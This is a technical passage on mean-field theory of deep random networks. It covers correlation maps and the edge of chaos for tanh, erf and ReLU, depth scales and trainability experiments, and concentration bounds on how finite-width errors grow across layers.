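Its series has the weights p₀ = 0.096, p₁ = 0.823, p₃ = 0.063 and p₅ = 0.013, with about 0.005 left for all higher degrees. Starting from 1, the nonlinear terms raise χ₁ by 0.214 and the bias lowers it by 0.096, which gives χ₁ = 1.118. The second fixed point is at c* ≈ 0.65, where the slope of f is 0.92.

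The table follows two pairs of inputs, all with length q* from the start. In layer 1, one pair is perpendicular and the other is nearly parallel.

| Layer | Correlation, starting at 0 | Correlation, starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.990 |
| 6 | 0.339 | 0.983 |
| 11 | 0.482 | 0.971 |
| 21 | 0.590 | 0.927 |
| 31 | 0.625 | 0.851 |

The values in both columns move towards 0.65, but neither reaches it after thirty layers. The squared distance between the nearly parallel inputs grows by a factor of 2.9 in the first ten layers. Multiplying by χ₁ ten times would give a factor of 3.1. The difference comes from the curvature of f, which matters more as the distance grows.

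Near c*, a deviation in the correlation shrinks by 8% per layer, whereas a deviation in the length shrinks by 64%. The correlation converges more slowly because its map lacks the negative φφ″ term that lowers the slope of the length map. In the tanh simulations of Poole and colleagues, correlations took about 20 layers to approach their fixed point, while lengths took about 4.

### ReLU from perpendicular inputs

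For ReLU the dual activation follows from a probability. Two standard Gaussian numbers with correlation c are both positive with probability ½ − arccos(c)/(2π). That is also the average product of two step functions, and the step function is the derivative of ReLU. Daniely and colleagues show that the dual of a derivative is the derivative of the dual, so integrating this expression gives the correlation map for σ_w² = 2 without biases:

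f(c) = [√(1−c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π.

For two perpendicular inputs, c rises from 0 to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 in successive layers, and the angle between the vectors shrinks from 90° to 71°, 60° and 53°. If the inputs have equal length q, the squared distance between them falls from 2q to 1.36q, 1.01q and 0.79q. The distance shrinks even though χ₁ = 1 because χ₁ is the growth factor only for small distances, and these are large.

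For ReLU, distance and correlation must be treated separately because length has no attracting fixed point. Without biases, σ_w² multiplies the covariance and both lengths by the same factor, so changing it makes the vectors longer or shorter but leaves their correlation unchanged. The map above therefore holds for every weight variance, and its slope at c = 1 is always 1. Hayou and colleagues therefore define the edge of chaos for ReLU by two conditions: the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is 1, and the lengths stay bounded. Among the points that meet both conditions, only σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, the initialization of Kaiming He and colleagues, also preserves lengths. With positive biases and σ_w² < 2, a steady length exists, the slope is σ_w²/2, and correlations approach 1 exponentially.

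### Compression at the edge of chaos

The name "edge of chaos" suggests that distances there stay as they are. The ReLU sequence shows that this is true only in the limit of small distances. For a smooth activation function one can calculate the loss by writing ε = 1 − c and expanding f around c = 1 to second order:

εˡ⁺¹ = χ₁ εˡ − κ (εˡ)², with κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²].

On the edge of chaos the linear term preserves ε and the quadratic term lowers it. As with the length of tanh at its critical point, taking reciprocals turns the recursion into addition. Each layer adds about κ to 1/ε, so after l layers

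1/εˡ ≈ 1/ε⁰ + κl.

Once κl is much larger than 1/ε⁰, the starting value has little effect and 1 − c ≈ 1/(κl). Hayou and colleagues prove this limit for a class of activation functions that includes tanh, SiLU and ELU.

For erf on the edge of chaos, κ equals 2q*²/(1+4q*), which is 0.27 at σ_b² = 0.1. Three pairs of inputs that start with ε at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 have 1/ε of 2, 10 and 100. A hundred layers add about 27 to each reciprocal, so ε ends near 0.035, 0.027 and 0.008. The first two values differed by a factor of 5 at the start and differ by a factor of 1.3 at the end, while the smallest has hardly changed. Compression therefore erases the distinction between moderately similar and very different inputs first.

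ReLU needs a separate calculation because its slope jumps at zero. Its series has infinitely many terms whose weights fall off so slowly that f″(1), and with it κ, is infinite. From the second derivative f″(c) = 1/(π√(1−c²)) one obtains instead

εˡ⁺¹ ≈ εˡ − (2√2/(3π)) (εˡ)^(3/2).

Now 1/√ε grows by about √2/(3π) = 0.15 per layer, which leads to

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²).

At layer 100 this formula gives 0.0044, while iterating the map itself from perpendicular inputs gives about 0.0036. The erf network above has an ε roughly ten times as large at the same depth. Hayou and colleagues conclude that smooth activation functions carry information deeper than ReLU does. They also show that a simple residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, preserves the 1/l² law of a ReLU network and changes only the constant. With a weight variance of 2 in the residual branch, ε is four times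 as large as without the connection.

With a smooth activation function, one can also slow the compression by moving along the edge of chaos. For tanh and erf, κ is about 2q*² when q* is small, so differences between short vectors shrink slowly, but the network is then almost linear. Hayou and colleagues propose matching the compression to the depth L by choosing the bias variance so that 1/κ ≈ L. They trained tanh networks of width 300 on MNIST and searched for the best σ_b in steps of 0.02. The search gave 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02 for 30, 50 and 200 layers. The rule gives 0.071, 0.030 and 0.022, each within one step of the search result.

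Caesar found a similar rule by measurement. He sent 128 pairs of inputs, with ε between 0.001 and 1, through random tanh networks and estimated how much information about the initial ε survives. Along the edge of chaos, the estimate stays constant while κL is small and begins to fall at κL ≈ 2. By then, according to the formula for 1/ε, the ratio of the largest to the smallest ε has shrunk by a factor of about 1 + κL = 3. The two rules differ by a factor of 2 in κ, and so by a factor of about 1.4 in q*.

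A large q* also makes training harder. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that beyond a certain point along the edge of chaos, saturation (the flattening of tanh at large arguments) begins to hamper training, so starting on the edge of chaos is necessary for the best trainability but not sufficient.

### Depth scales

Away from the edge of chaos the approach to the fixed point is exponential, and Schoenholz and colleagues summarize it by a depth scale, as they did for the length, with the slope of f at c* in place of F′(q*):

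ξ_c = −1/ln f′(c*), with f′(c*) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] at correlation c*.

In the ordered phase, c* is 1 and ξ_c is −1/ln χ₁. In the erf example, ξ_c is about 11 layers and ξ_q is about 1. As χ₁ approaches 1 from either side, c* and the slope there both approach 1, so ξ_c grows without limit, roughly as 1/|χ₁ − 1|. The rates that Schoenholz and colleagues measured by iterating the tanh maps also agreed well with the formula for ξ_c.

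Gradients follow a related rule. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies their mean square by χ₁, if the backward weights are treated as independent of the forward weights. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues checked this on MNIST with random networks of 240 layers and width 300. The gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, at rates close to the prediction except near the edge of chaos, where they deviated mainly because of the finite width.

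Dropout changes the correlation map in a way that has no counterpart for the length. If two copies of the same input pass through a layer with separately drawn dropout masks, the masks remove different neurons, and the copies no longer agree. With survival probability ρ, the map sends c = 1 to

1 − ((1−ρ)/(ρ q*)) σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²],

where q* is the steady length with dropout. In the erf example, a survival probability of 0.99 turns two identical inputs into a pair with correlation 0.991 in a single layer. A correlation of 1 is then no longer a fixed point, the sharp border between the phases disappears, and ξ_c stays finite for all variances.

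### The trainable-depth experiment

Schoenholz and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a random network can learn only if information about its inputs reaches the output, which requires a depth not much larger than ξ_c. To test this, they trained fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers, weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. They used MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and with RMSProp, which adapts the step size of each weight.

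In plots of training accuracy against depth and weight variance, the deepest trainable networks were at the edge of chaos, and the maximum trainable depth fell on both sides. This maximum roughly followed the curve L = 6ξ_c. It was similar for both data sets and both optimizers, and for training runs of 200 to 14,000 steps. By this rule, a 300-layer network in the ordered phase needs χ₁ of at least e^(−6/300) ≈ 0.98 to train.

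Theory explains the shape of the curve but not the number 6, which Schoenholz and colleagues read off the plots. At a depth of 6ξ_c, a deviation in the correlation has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. The shape alone also does not identify the cause, because near the edge of chaos the depth scale of gradients, 1/|ln χ₁|, is close to ξ_c. In the erf example the two are 9 and 11 layers. Dropout separates the two scales, because rescaling the weight variance can keep the size of the gradients stable while ξ_c remains finite. In the dropout experiments, a survival probability of 0.99 was enough to limit the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and ξ_c still predicted the trainable region. This is the best evidence in the paper that the correlation between inputs, and not only the size of the gradients, limits the trainable depth.

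Hayou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 at a depth of 200 and width 300. On MNIST, tanh networks on the edge of chaos reached 97.2% test accuracy and ReLU networks 93.6%, while with σ_w = σ_b = 1 both stayed near 10%, which is chance level. On CIFAR10, tanh reached 44.1% and ReLU 36.6%, in line with distances between inputs shrinking more slowly with depth for smooth activation functions. The failure at σ_w = σ_b = 1 is a weak test of the depth scale because χ₁ for tanh is about 0.4 there, which makes 200 layers about 180 depth scales.

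*Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* (D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the underlying phase diagram on untrained networks. It measured the distance between two inputs after 1000 layers of random erf networks over a grid of weight and bias variances. At width 1000, the border between variances where the distance vanishes and those where it survives was nearly the same for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and two designs based on Fourier transforms. At σ_b = 1, the paper places this border at σ_w around 1.6, and the erf formula above gives 1.65. At width 100 the border became ragged, an effect of finite width.

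At shallow depths, independent pairs of inputs and pairs that differed by only one part in 100,000 gave very different distances, but at 1000 layers they gave the same distance. The squared distance of the close pair has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁰ to match that of the independent pair, which takes about 200 layers at a growth factor of χ₁ = 1.12. D'Inverno and colleagues recommend moderate depth near the edge of chaos, because very deep networks either erase differences between inputs or amplify noise.

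Caesar trained networks of width 64 without normalization layers or residual connections, which deep networks in practice usually rely on. He trained a hundred networks per setting for two epochs on MNIST. At 32 layers, all tanh networks with σ_w² of 1 or more reached 94 to 95% accuracy. At 96 layers, tanh networks on the mean-field edge of chaos, with q* chosen by the compression rule, reached 89%, compared with 71% for σ_w² = 1 and 57% for σ_w² = 2. Part of that advantage comes from Caesar's separate variance for the first layer.

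The result for σ_w² = 2 does not fit the 2016 rule. A tanh network without biases has ξ_c ≈ 22 at this variance, so 96 layers is well within the limit of 6ξ_c ≈ 130. The short training and the width, which ξ_c does not depend on, may each have contributed to the low accuracy.

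## How close one finite layer comes to its expectation

Within a single layer, the error of mean-field theory comes only from putting an expectation in place of the average over N neurons. With the pre-activations of layer l written as √Qˡ zⱼ, as for the length map, this error is

Qˡ⁺¹ − F(Qˡ) = σ_w² · [ (1/N) Σⱼ φ(√Qˡ zⱼ)² − E[φ(√Qˡ z)²] ].

The error of one layer is therefore σ_w² times the difference between an average of N independent numbers and their common expectation. Caesar gives the variance of this error as σ_w⁴(E[φ⁴] − E[φ²]²)/N, with both expectations taken at the length Qˡ.

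In the erf network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0.1, for example, φ² has an expectation of 0.473 and a standard deviation of 0.35 at the steady length. At width 1000, the layer average of φ² has a standard deviation of 0.011. The conditional variance of the next layer's preactivations therefore has a standard deviation of 0.022, about 2% of its expected value of 1.046.

The standard deviation gives the typical size of the error, but not how often much larger errors occur. Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average of independent random numbers differs from its expectation by more than a given amount t.

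### Bounded activation functions

For tanh and erf, φ² always lies between 0 and 1. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, an average of N independent numbers in this range deviates from its expectation by t or more with probability at most

2 exp(−2Nt²).

The proof uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For any λ > 0, the average exceeds its expectation by at least t with probability at most e^(−λNt) times the expectation of e^(λS), where S is the sum of all N deviations. Because the numbers are independent, that expectation is a product of N equal factors, and for a number confined to an interval of length 1 each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). The bound, e^(N(λ²/8 − λt)), is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2Nt²). Adding the same bound for deviations in the other direction gives the factor of 2.

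To find the error that a layer stays within with probability 1 − δ, one sets the bound equal to δ and solves for t:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

With N = 1000 and δ = 0.01, this gives t ≈ 0.05. Halving t requires four times the width, but reducing the failure probability δ to 0.0001 raises t only to 0.07. In the erf network, the weight variance doubles the error, so Qˡ⁺¹ lies within about 0.10 of F(Qˡ) in at least 99% of random draws.

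The bound is somewhat loose. With the actual standard deviation of φ², 99% of the averages lie within about 0.028 of their expectation, not 0.05. But Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of φ², so it holds for any length and any activation function with values between −1 and 1.

### Unbounded activation functions

Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded variables, so it does not apply to ReLU outputs, which have no upper limit. It also does not apply to the length q, even in a tanh network, because q is an average of squared Gaussian variables.

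The argument still works because very large values are rare enough. A function with Lipschitz constant K (K = 1 for ReLU) satisfies |φ(h)| ≤ |φ(0)| + K|h|, so its square grows at most like h². For a Gaussian h of variance Q, the probability that h² exceeds x is at most e^(−x/(2Q)). A nonnegative random variable X is sub-exponential with scale s if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least as fast as e^(−x/s), up to a constant factor. Equivalently, E[e^(λX)] is finite for all λ close enough to zero, which the proof of Hoeffding's inequality requires in order to work for at least some λ.

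Bernstein's inequality covers this case. For an average of N independent sub-exponential numbers with scale s, the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most

2 exp(−cN · min(t²/s², t/s)),

where c is a constant that depends on neither N nor the distribution. Small deviations follow the same law as in Hoeffding's inequality, with t² in the exponent. For deviations larger than s the exponent grows only in proportion to t, so large errors are less rare than for a bounded function.

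The average of N squared standard Gaussian numbers shows both regimes in one formula. Here E[e^(λz²)] = 1/√(1−2λ), which is finite only for λ < 1/2, and the best choice of λ bounds the probability that the average exceeds 1 + t by

exp(−(N/2)(t − ln(1+t))).

For small t the exponent is about −Nt²/4, and for large t it approaches −Nt/2. At N = 1000, the average has at most about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 1.15. The true threshold for a 0.5% chance is 1.12.

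Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, base their analysis of Lipschitz activation functions on Cramér's theorem. If E[e^(λX)] is finite near λ = 0, the probability that the mean of N independent copies of X deviates from its expectation by a fixed amount falls exponentially with N, and optimizing over λ gives the correct rate. For example, we can calculate this rate for the event that the conditional variance at least doubles in a single ReLU layer with σ_w² = 2 and no biases. Each neuron outputs zero with probability ½, so the expectation of e^(λφ²) at length 1 is ½ + ½/√(1−2λ). Optimizing over λ shows that the probability of doubling is at most e^(−0.065N), which is 1.6% at width 64 and about 10⁻²⁸ at width 1000.

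For φ(h) = h³, which is not Lipschitz, a rare large input to one neuron can move a whole layer far from its expectation. At Q = 1 the expectation of φ² = h⁶ is 15. A single neuron with |h| = 5 contributes 15,625 to the sum, which raises the average over 1000 neurons by almost 16 and so about doubles it. About one layer in 1,700 has a neuron with |h| ≥ 5. With ReLU, a single neuron would never double the average in practice.

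### Distances need a relative error

An error of 0.02 is harmless in a length near 1, but it can be serious in the squared distance between two similar inputs, which may be far smaller than 0.02.

Two vectors of length 1 with an angle of 0.01 between them have a squared distance of about 0.0001. Bounding the errors of Q₁₁, Q₂₂ and Q₁₂ separately gives no information about the next squared distance, Q₁₁ + Q₂₂ − 2Q₁₂, because at width 1000 each bound is hundreds of times larger than the squared distance. Daniely and colleagues bound the additive error of the inner product between two inputs in this way. At fixed depth, the width they need for an error ε grows as 1/ε², so an error of 0.0001 would require more than 10⁸ neurons per layer.

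The additive bound is far too pessimistic if φ is Lipschitz. The three errors come from the same neurons, and for similar inputs they almost cancel. One sees this by bounding the distance directly. Write u and u′ for a neuron's two pre-activations and D for the variance of their difference, so that u − u′ = √D η with a standard Gaussian η. The Lipschitz condition then gives

[φ(u) − φ(u′)]² ≤ K²(u − u′)² = K² D η².

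Each summand in the next squared distance is at most K²D times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The summands divided by K²D are therefore sub-exponential with a scale that does not depend on D. Bernstein's inequality then bounds the error of the average by K²D times a number of order 1/√N, so the error shrinks in proportion to the squared distance D. With a thousand neurons, the error in predicting the next squared distance is at most several percent of σ_w²K²D, whether D is 0.1 or 10⁻²⁰.

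The same inequality implies that one layer multiplies any squared distance D by at most σ_w²K² times the average of N squared standard Gaussian numbers. At width N = 1000, this average is below about 1.15 in at least 99.5% of draws.

For small distances the size of the relative error is known. As in the derivation of χ₁, each summand is then about D times φ′(u)²η², with u and η independent up to corrections of order 1/√N. Caesar obtains the variance of the layer average, relative to the square of its expectation, as

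(1/N) · (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1).

The factor 3 is the fourth moment of η. For a linear function the bracket equals 2, and for ReLU it equals 5. For erf both expectations are Gaussian integrals, and the bracket becomes 3(1+4q)/√(1+8q) − 1. Its value is 2 at q = 0, 4.1 at the steady length of the example network and 41 at q = 100. Long vectors push most neurons into the flat parts of erf, where a small change in the input barely changes the output. The few neurons near zero account for almost all of the difference, so the average has fewer effective terms.

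The table gives the standard deviation of one layer's error, relative to the expected value, for the conditional variance Q and for the squared distance D. The erf network is the one from the example above, at its steady length. The ReLU and step networks have σ_w² = 2 and no biases. The step function is 1 for positive h and 0 otherwise.

| Quantity | N = 64 | N = 1000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
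| erf, Q | 8% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| erf, D for small distances | 25% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| ReLU, Q | 28% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| ReLU, D for small distances | 28% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| step, Q | 13% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| step, D at an angle of 0.01 | 220% | 56% | 18% |

In the erf network, distances scatter three times as much as lengths. Saturation makes neurons contribute more equally to the length but less equally to a small distance. Accurate lengths in a simulation are therefore not evidence that small distances are equally accurate.

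### The step function

The last row of the table is for the step function, which is bounded and has well-behaved lengths but is not Lipschitz. A step neuron's output changes between two inputs only if its pre-activations have opposite signs. For inputs separated by an angle θ, this happens with probability θ/π, which also follows from the dual activation of the step function that Daniely and colleagues list. Amari's 1974 law for on-off neurons comes from the same probability.

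An angle of 0.01 flips a fraction 0.01/π ≈ 0.0032 of the neurons. Each flip contributes 1 to the sum of squared differences, however small the change in the pre-activation that caused it. The average squared difference is therefore 0.0032, which is 32 times the squared distance of 0.0001 before the activation function. At an angle of 0.001 the factor is 318. The factor grows without bound as the angle goes to zero, so the growth factor χ₁ is infinite and a step network has no edge of chaos. In mean-field theory with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, an angle of 0.01 grows to 0.08, 0.23 and 0.38 in the next three layers.

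Finite width adds a second problem. At width 1000, the number of flipped neurons roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 3.2 and standard deviation 1.8. In 4% of draws no neuron flips, so both inputs produce the same output in this layer and in all later layers. At an angle of 0.001 this happens in 73% of draws. In the rest, the squared distance is at least a thousandth of σ_w², so the expected value of 0.0003 times σ_w² matches neither outcome. The relative error is about √(π/(Nθ)), which grows without limit as the inputs approach each other, whereas for Lipschitz functions it stays near a constant times 1/√N.

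Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the step function, since the squared differences are 0 or 1. At width 1000, it shows with 99% probability that the flipped fraction is within 0.05 of its expected value, 0.0032. This bound is too loose to be useful because 0.05 is about 16 times the expected value.

### A theorem for almost any activation function

The step function and the cube both lie outside the Lipschitz class, yet their lengths do converge to the mean-field values as the width grows. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *On the effect of the activation function*, prove this for a very broad class. They call an activation function permissible if it meets three conditions:

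- It is bounded on every finite interval.
- For large |x|, |φ(x)| grows more slowly than exp(εx²) for every ε > 0.
- It is measurable, a technical condition that any function one could write down in practice meets.

All activation functions in common use are permissible. A permissible function need not be continuous, let alone Lipschitz.

By their theorem, the lengths converge in probability to their mean-field values as the width grows. This holds for any input whose components are each 1 or −1, at any fixed depth and for any variances σ_w² and σ_b². For every tolerance ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, there is a width N₀ such that, in a network of width N₀ or more, the lengths in all layers lie within ε of their mean-field values with probability at least 1 − δ.

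The proof is by induction over the layers and tracks two quantities in each, the length q and the mean square r of the outputs φ(h). Suppose that r in layer l − 1 is close to its mean-field value. Then the conditional variance of layer l, Qˡ = σ_w²r + σ_b², is also close to its mean-field value. Given layer l − 1, the pre-activations in layer l are independent Gaussian variables with variance Qˡ. It remains to show that q and r in layer l are close to their mean-field values.

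The first concerns how little the expectation of φ² changes when the variance is slightly wrong. Long and Sedghi cut off the tails beyond some large value a. The growth condition makes their contribution small for all variances near the right one. Between −a and a, φ² is bounded, and two Gaussians with nearly equal variances assign nearly equal probabilities to every event, so the expectations nearly agree there too.

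The remaining step is to go from expectations to the averages in an actual network. The proof uses the weak law of large numbers, by which an average of independent numbers with a finite expectation converges in probability to that expectation. The theorem then follows by adding up the failure probabilities of a fixed number of layers.

The weak law has no rate, so the theorem does not specify N₀, but for a single layer Chebyshev's inequality gives a rate. If φ is permissible, φ⁴ also has a finite Gaussian expectation, because it still grows more slowly than any exp(εx²). The variance of φ² is therefore finite, and the probability of a deviation of t or more is at most Var(φ²)/(Nt²). In the erf example at width 1000, the layer average is then within 0.11 of its expectation with at least 99% probability. This error is about twice Hoeffding's 0.05. Chebyshev's bound falls only as 1/N, and no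 bound for the cube can fall exponentially with N. The rate therefore depends on the activation function even within the permissible class, and over many layers it also depends on how errors add up.

### Where the length map fails

Long and Sedghi also give functions that break the conditions. Their first example is φ(x) = 1/x, with φ(0) = 0, which is unbounded near zero. In a network without biases, the first-layer pre-activations are Gaussian with variance σ_w². Each second-layer pre-activation is a sum of N terms W/h, in which both W and h are Gaussian, and the ratio of two such numbers has a Cauchy distribution. This distribution is bell-shaped like the Gaussian, but its tails are so heavy that it has neither a mean nor a variance. A weight has a standard deviation of σ_w/√N and h one of σ_w, so each ratio has scale 1/√N, and σ_w cancels. Independent Cauchy numbers add their scales, which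 gives the sum a scale of

N · 1/√N = √N.

Half of the second-layer pre-activations are larger in absolute value than this scale, which is 10 at width 100 and 32 at width 1000, however small σ_w is. As the network widens, the pre-activations spread further apart and do not approach a limit.

Large second-layer pre-activations come from first-layer pre-activations h that are close to zero. Given the first layer, the second-layer pre-activations are still Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the average of 1/h² over N neurons. The smallest |h|, which is of order σ_w/N, dominates this average and makes it of order N. Long and Sedghi simulated 100 networks at each of the widths 10, 100 and 1000. The pooled values fitted the Cauchy distribution well and a Gaussian distribution badly. When they plotted nine networks of width 1000 separately, the typical size of the values differed from network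 to network. In a network with a first-layer value unusually close to zero, all second-layer values tended to be large.

Their other example, φ(x) = exp(αx²) with α > 0, grows just too fast. Its length map contains

E[φ(√q z)²] = E[exp(2αq z²)] = 1/√(1 − 4αq),

which is finite only for q < 1/(4α). At α = 1/4, the expectation is 3.2 at a length of 0.9, 10 at a length of 0.99 and infinite from 1 onwards. (The proof by Long and Sedghi prints a threshold of 1/(4α²). For α > 1 that value is too small, but their conclusion that the map can be undefined from the second layer on holds with 1/(4α).) A network of finite width still has a finite length in every layer, since it averages N finite numbers. Once q ≥ 1/(4α), however, that average grows without limit as the layer widens.

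The variance of φ² involves E[exp(4αq z²)], which is infinite for q ≥ 1/(8α), half the threshold of 1/(4α). For q between these two values, the length map is finite and the layer average converges to it, but more slowly than 1/√N.

### Corrections to the original derivation

Poole and colleagues described their analysis as valid for arbitrary nonlinearities. They derived the length map by claiming that the pre-activations of a wide layer are Gaussian, because each is a sum of many independent terms, and independent of each other, because the weights into different neurons are independent. Long and Sedghi contradict both claims. When φ(x) = 1/x, the pre-activations are not Gaussian at any width and the length does not converge as the width grows, so the length map does not hold for every φ.

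For the claim of independence, an exotic function is unnecessary. Long and Sedghi compute how the squares of two second-layer pre-activations vary together. With x for the output of a first-layer neuron, they find

Cov(h₁², h₂²) = σ_w⁴ (E[x⁴] − E[x²]²) / N.

As in Nica and Ortmann's formula, this is the variance of Q. For ReLU without biases, and an input of ones and minus ones, E[x²] = σ_w²/2 and E[x⁴] = 3σ_w⁴/2, so the covariance is 5σ_w⁸/(4N). The outputs of a step function are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both E[x²] and E[x⁴] then equal ½, and the covariance is

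σ_w⁴ (½ − ¼) / N = σ_w⁴/(4N).

The paper's preprint has 3σ_w⁴/(4N) here, which is three times the value from its own formula. Both values are positive, which is enough to prove that the neurons are dependent.

In a single wide layer, h₁ and h₂ are weakly dependent. For the step function with σ_w² = 2 and N = 1000, the correlation between h₁² and h₂² is about 0.0005. The length map holds despite this dependence because it requires only that averages over a layer converge, which they do for permissible functions.

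### Simulating the layers exactly

The simulation without weight matrices allows a test of the bounds at any width. For a pair of inputs, Caesar follows the values z for one input and the differences δ = z − z′ between the two. Given a layer, the next layer's pairs (zᵢ, δᵢ) are N independent draws from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. It has mean zero, variances Q and D, and the covariance

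K_zδ = σ_w² · (1/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ) [φ(zⱼ) − φ(zⱼ − δⱼ)].

The bias variance cancels here, as it does in D. One layer of the simulation takes two steps:

1. Compute Q, D and K_zδ from the current vectors z and δ.
2. Draw two independent standard Gaussian numbers ζ and ξ for each neuron, and set z = √Q ζ and δ = √D (rζ + √(1−r²) ξ), where r = K_zδ/√(QD).

The new vectors have exactly the distribution that a freshly drawn weight matrix and bias vector would produce. Here r is the correlation between the signal and the difference. It is zero on average for small distances but varies by order 1/√N from layer to layer, so a simulation that drew z and δ independently would be slightly wrong.

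In a deep network D can grow or shrink by many orders of magnitude, and when the distance is very small, subtracting two almost equal values of φ loses most of the accurate digits. For very small distances, Caesar therefore replaces φ(z) − φ(z − δ) with φ′(z)δ, rescales δ to a mean square of 1 after every layer, and adds up the logarithms of the rescaling factors to get the logarithm of the squared distance at any depth. Because a layer needs so few random numbers, he can simulate 20,000 to 40,000 networks at widths of 16 and 64, enough to see rare events that a few hundred networks would miss.

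The method is exact only for Gaussian weights. Caesar draws the weight matrices explicitly when they are orthogonal, because their rows then depend on each other, and when an experiment sends several pairs of inputs through one network. In principle, several inputs do not require explicit matrices. Macci and colleagues note that for any finite set of k inputs, given the previous layer, the neurons of a layer are independent Gaussian vectors with k components and the same k × k covariance matrix. One can compute that matrix from the previous layer and draw N vectors with that covariance, which takes less computation than drawing the weights when k is much smaller than N.

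## How errors add up over many layers

Each layer of a deep network starts from a conditional variance that already differs slightly from its mean-field value, and adds its own sampling error. How far the network is from mean-field theory after many layers therefore depends on whether later layers enlarge or shrink earlier errors.

### The error recursion

Let q̄ˡ be the mean-field value of the length in layer l, and eˡ = Qˡ − q̄ˡ the error of one particular network. The mean-field value obeys q̄ˡ⁺¹ = F(q̄ˡ). The network obeys Qˡ⁺¹ = F(Qˡ) + ηˡ, where ηˡ is the sampling error of a single layer. Subtracting gives

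eˡ⁺¹ = [F(Qˡ) − F(q̄ˡ)] + ηˡ.

The bracket is the error inherited from the previous layer. Suppose that φ has Lipschitz constant K and that φ(0) = 0, so that |φ(h)| ≤ K|h|. For any number z, factoring the difference of two squares gives

|φ(√Q z)² − φ(√q̄ z)²| ≤ K|√Q − √q̄||z| · K(√Q + √q̄)|z| = K²|Q − q̄| z².

Averaging over a standard Gaussian z replaces z² by 1, and multiplying by σ_w² yields the recursion

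|eˡ⁺¹| ≤ β|eˡ| + |ηˡ|, with β = σ_w²K².

The first hidden layer has no error, because the input fixes Q¹ exactly. If no sampling error is larger than t, the error in layer l is at most t(1 + β + β² + … + β^(l−2)). There are three cases:

- For β < 1 the sum stays below 1/(1 − β), so the error is bounded at every depth.
- For β = 1 the bound is (l − 1)t and grows in proportion to depth.
- For β > 1 the bound is t(β^(l−1) − 1)/(β − 1) and grows exponentially.

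All sampling errors have to stay below t at once. If each of L layers breaks this limit with probability at most p, then at least one of them does so with probability at most Lp. This is the union bound, and it holds however the layers depend on each other. For activation functions with values between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies p, and the limit that all L layers respect with probability 1 − δ is

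t = σ_w² √(ln(2L/δ) / (2N)).

For a given t, the width the bound requires grows only logarithmically with the number of layers and the number of inputs. To cover the lengths of n inputs, the 2L in the logarithm becomes 2Ln. With 100 layers and δ = 0.01, going from one input to all 60,000 MNIST training images raises the logarithm from 9.9 to 20.9, so keeping the same t takes about twice the width. There are also n(n−1)/2 covariances to control. The products φ(u)φ(u′) range from −1 to 1, twice the range of φ², so the same t for them takes about four times the width, apart from the change in the logarithm.

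### Widths from the worst case

Daniely and colleagues turned this kind of argument into explicit widths. They describe a network by a skeleton S, a graph whose nodes stand for groups of neurons that receive the same inputs. In a fully connected network each hidden layer is one node. The number of nodes apart from the inputs is |S| and the longest path through the graph is depth(S), so for a fully connected network both equal L. Inputs have norm 1 and there are no biases, although a variant of the theorems allows them. The weight variance is 1/‖φ‖², where ‖φ‖² = E[φ(z)²], which keeps a length of 1 constant. They follow the normalized inner product of two inputs' activations in the last hidden layer,

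κ = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(1)) φ(hᵢ(2)) / ‖φ‖²,

whose mean-field value is a correlation.

Their first theorem covers smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and erf. Let C be a number such that φ and its first two derivatives never exceed C‖φ‖ in absolute value. If the width is at least

(4C⁴)^(depth(S)+1) · log(8|S|/δ) / ε²,

then for any given pair of inputs, κ lies within ε of its mean-field value with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is the recursion above, applied to the two lengths and the covariance together. One layer multiplies an inherited error by at most 2C². The required width depends on the square of the accumulated error, and squaring 2C² gives 4C⁴. The 8 comes from the union bound, with two directions of error for each of the four entries of a 2 × 2 covariance matrix.

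For erf, C is 1.66, so each additional layer multiplies the required width by 4C⁴, or about 30. At 20 layers, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 10³⁴ neurons per layer.

Their second theorem, for ReLU, is much better. A width of

constant · depth(S)² · log(|S|/δ) / ε²

suffices, but only for ε up to about 1/depth(S). The simple recursion would give ReLU a factor of β = 2 per layer, because σ_w² = 2 and K = 1. Daniely and colleagues instead differentiate the exact formula for the ReLU covariance. If both lengths are 1 and all three numbers are off by at most e, the next covariance is off by at most

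e · [√(1−c²)/π + 1 − arccos(c)/π],

and the bracket never exceeds 1. Errors then add without multiplying, and the sum of L equal errors produces the factor depth². If the lengths have already drifted away from 1, the factor per layer is slightly above 1. Keeping ε below 1/depth ensures that the product of all these factors stays bounded.

Because of this restriction, ε must be near 0.01 at 100 layers even if an error of 0.1 is acceptable. The required width then grows like depth⁴, which is 10⁸ at 100 layers before including the constant and the logarithm. Independent errors would partly cancel, so their sum would grow only like √L. By Nica and Ortmann's formula, the relative variance of a ReLU network's Q is about 5L/N when this is small, so a typical error of 10% at 100 layers requires a width of about 50,000.

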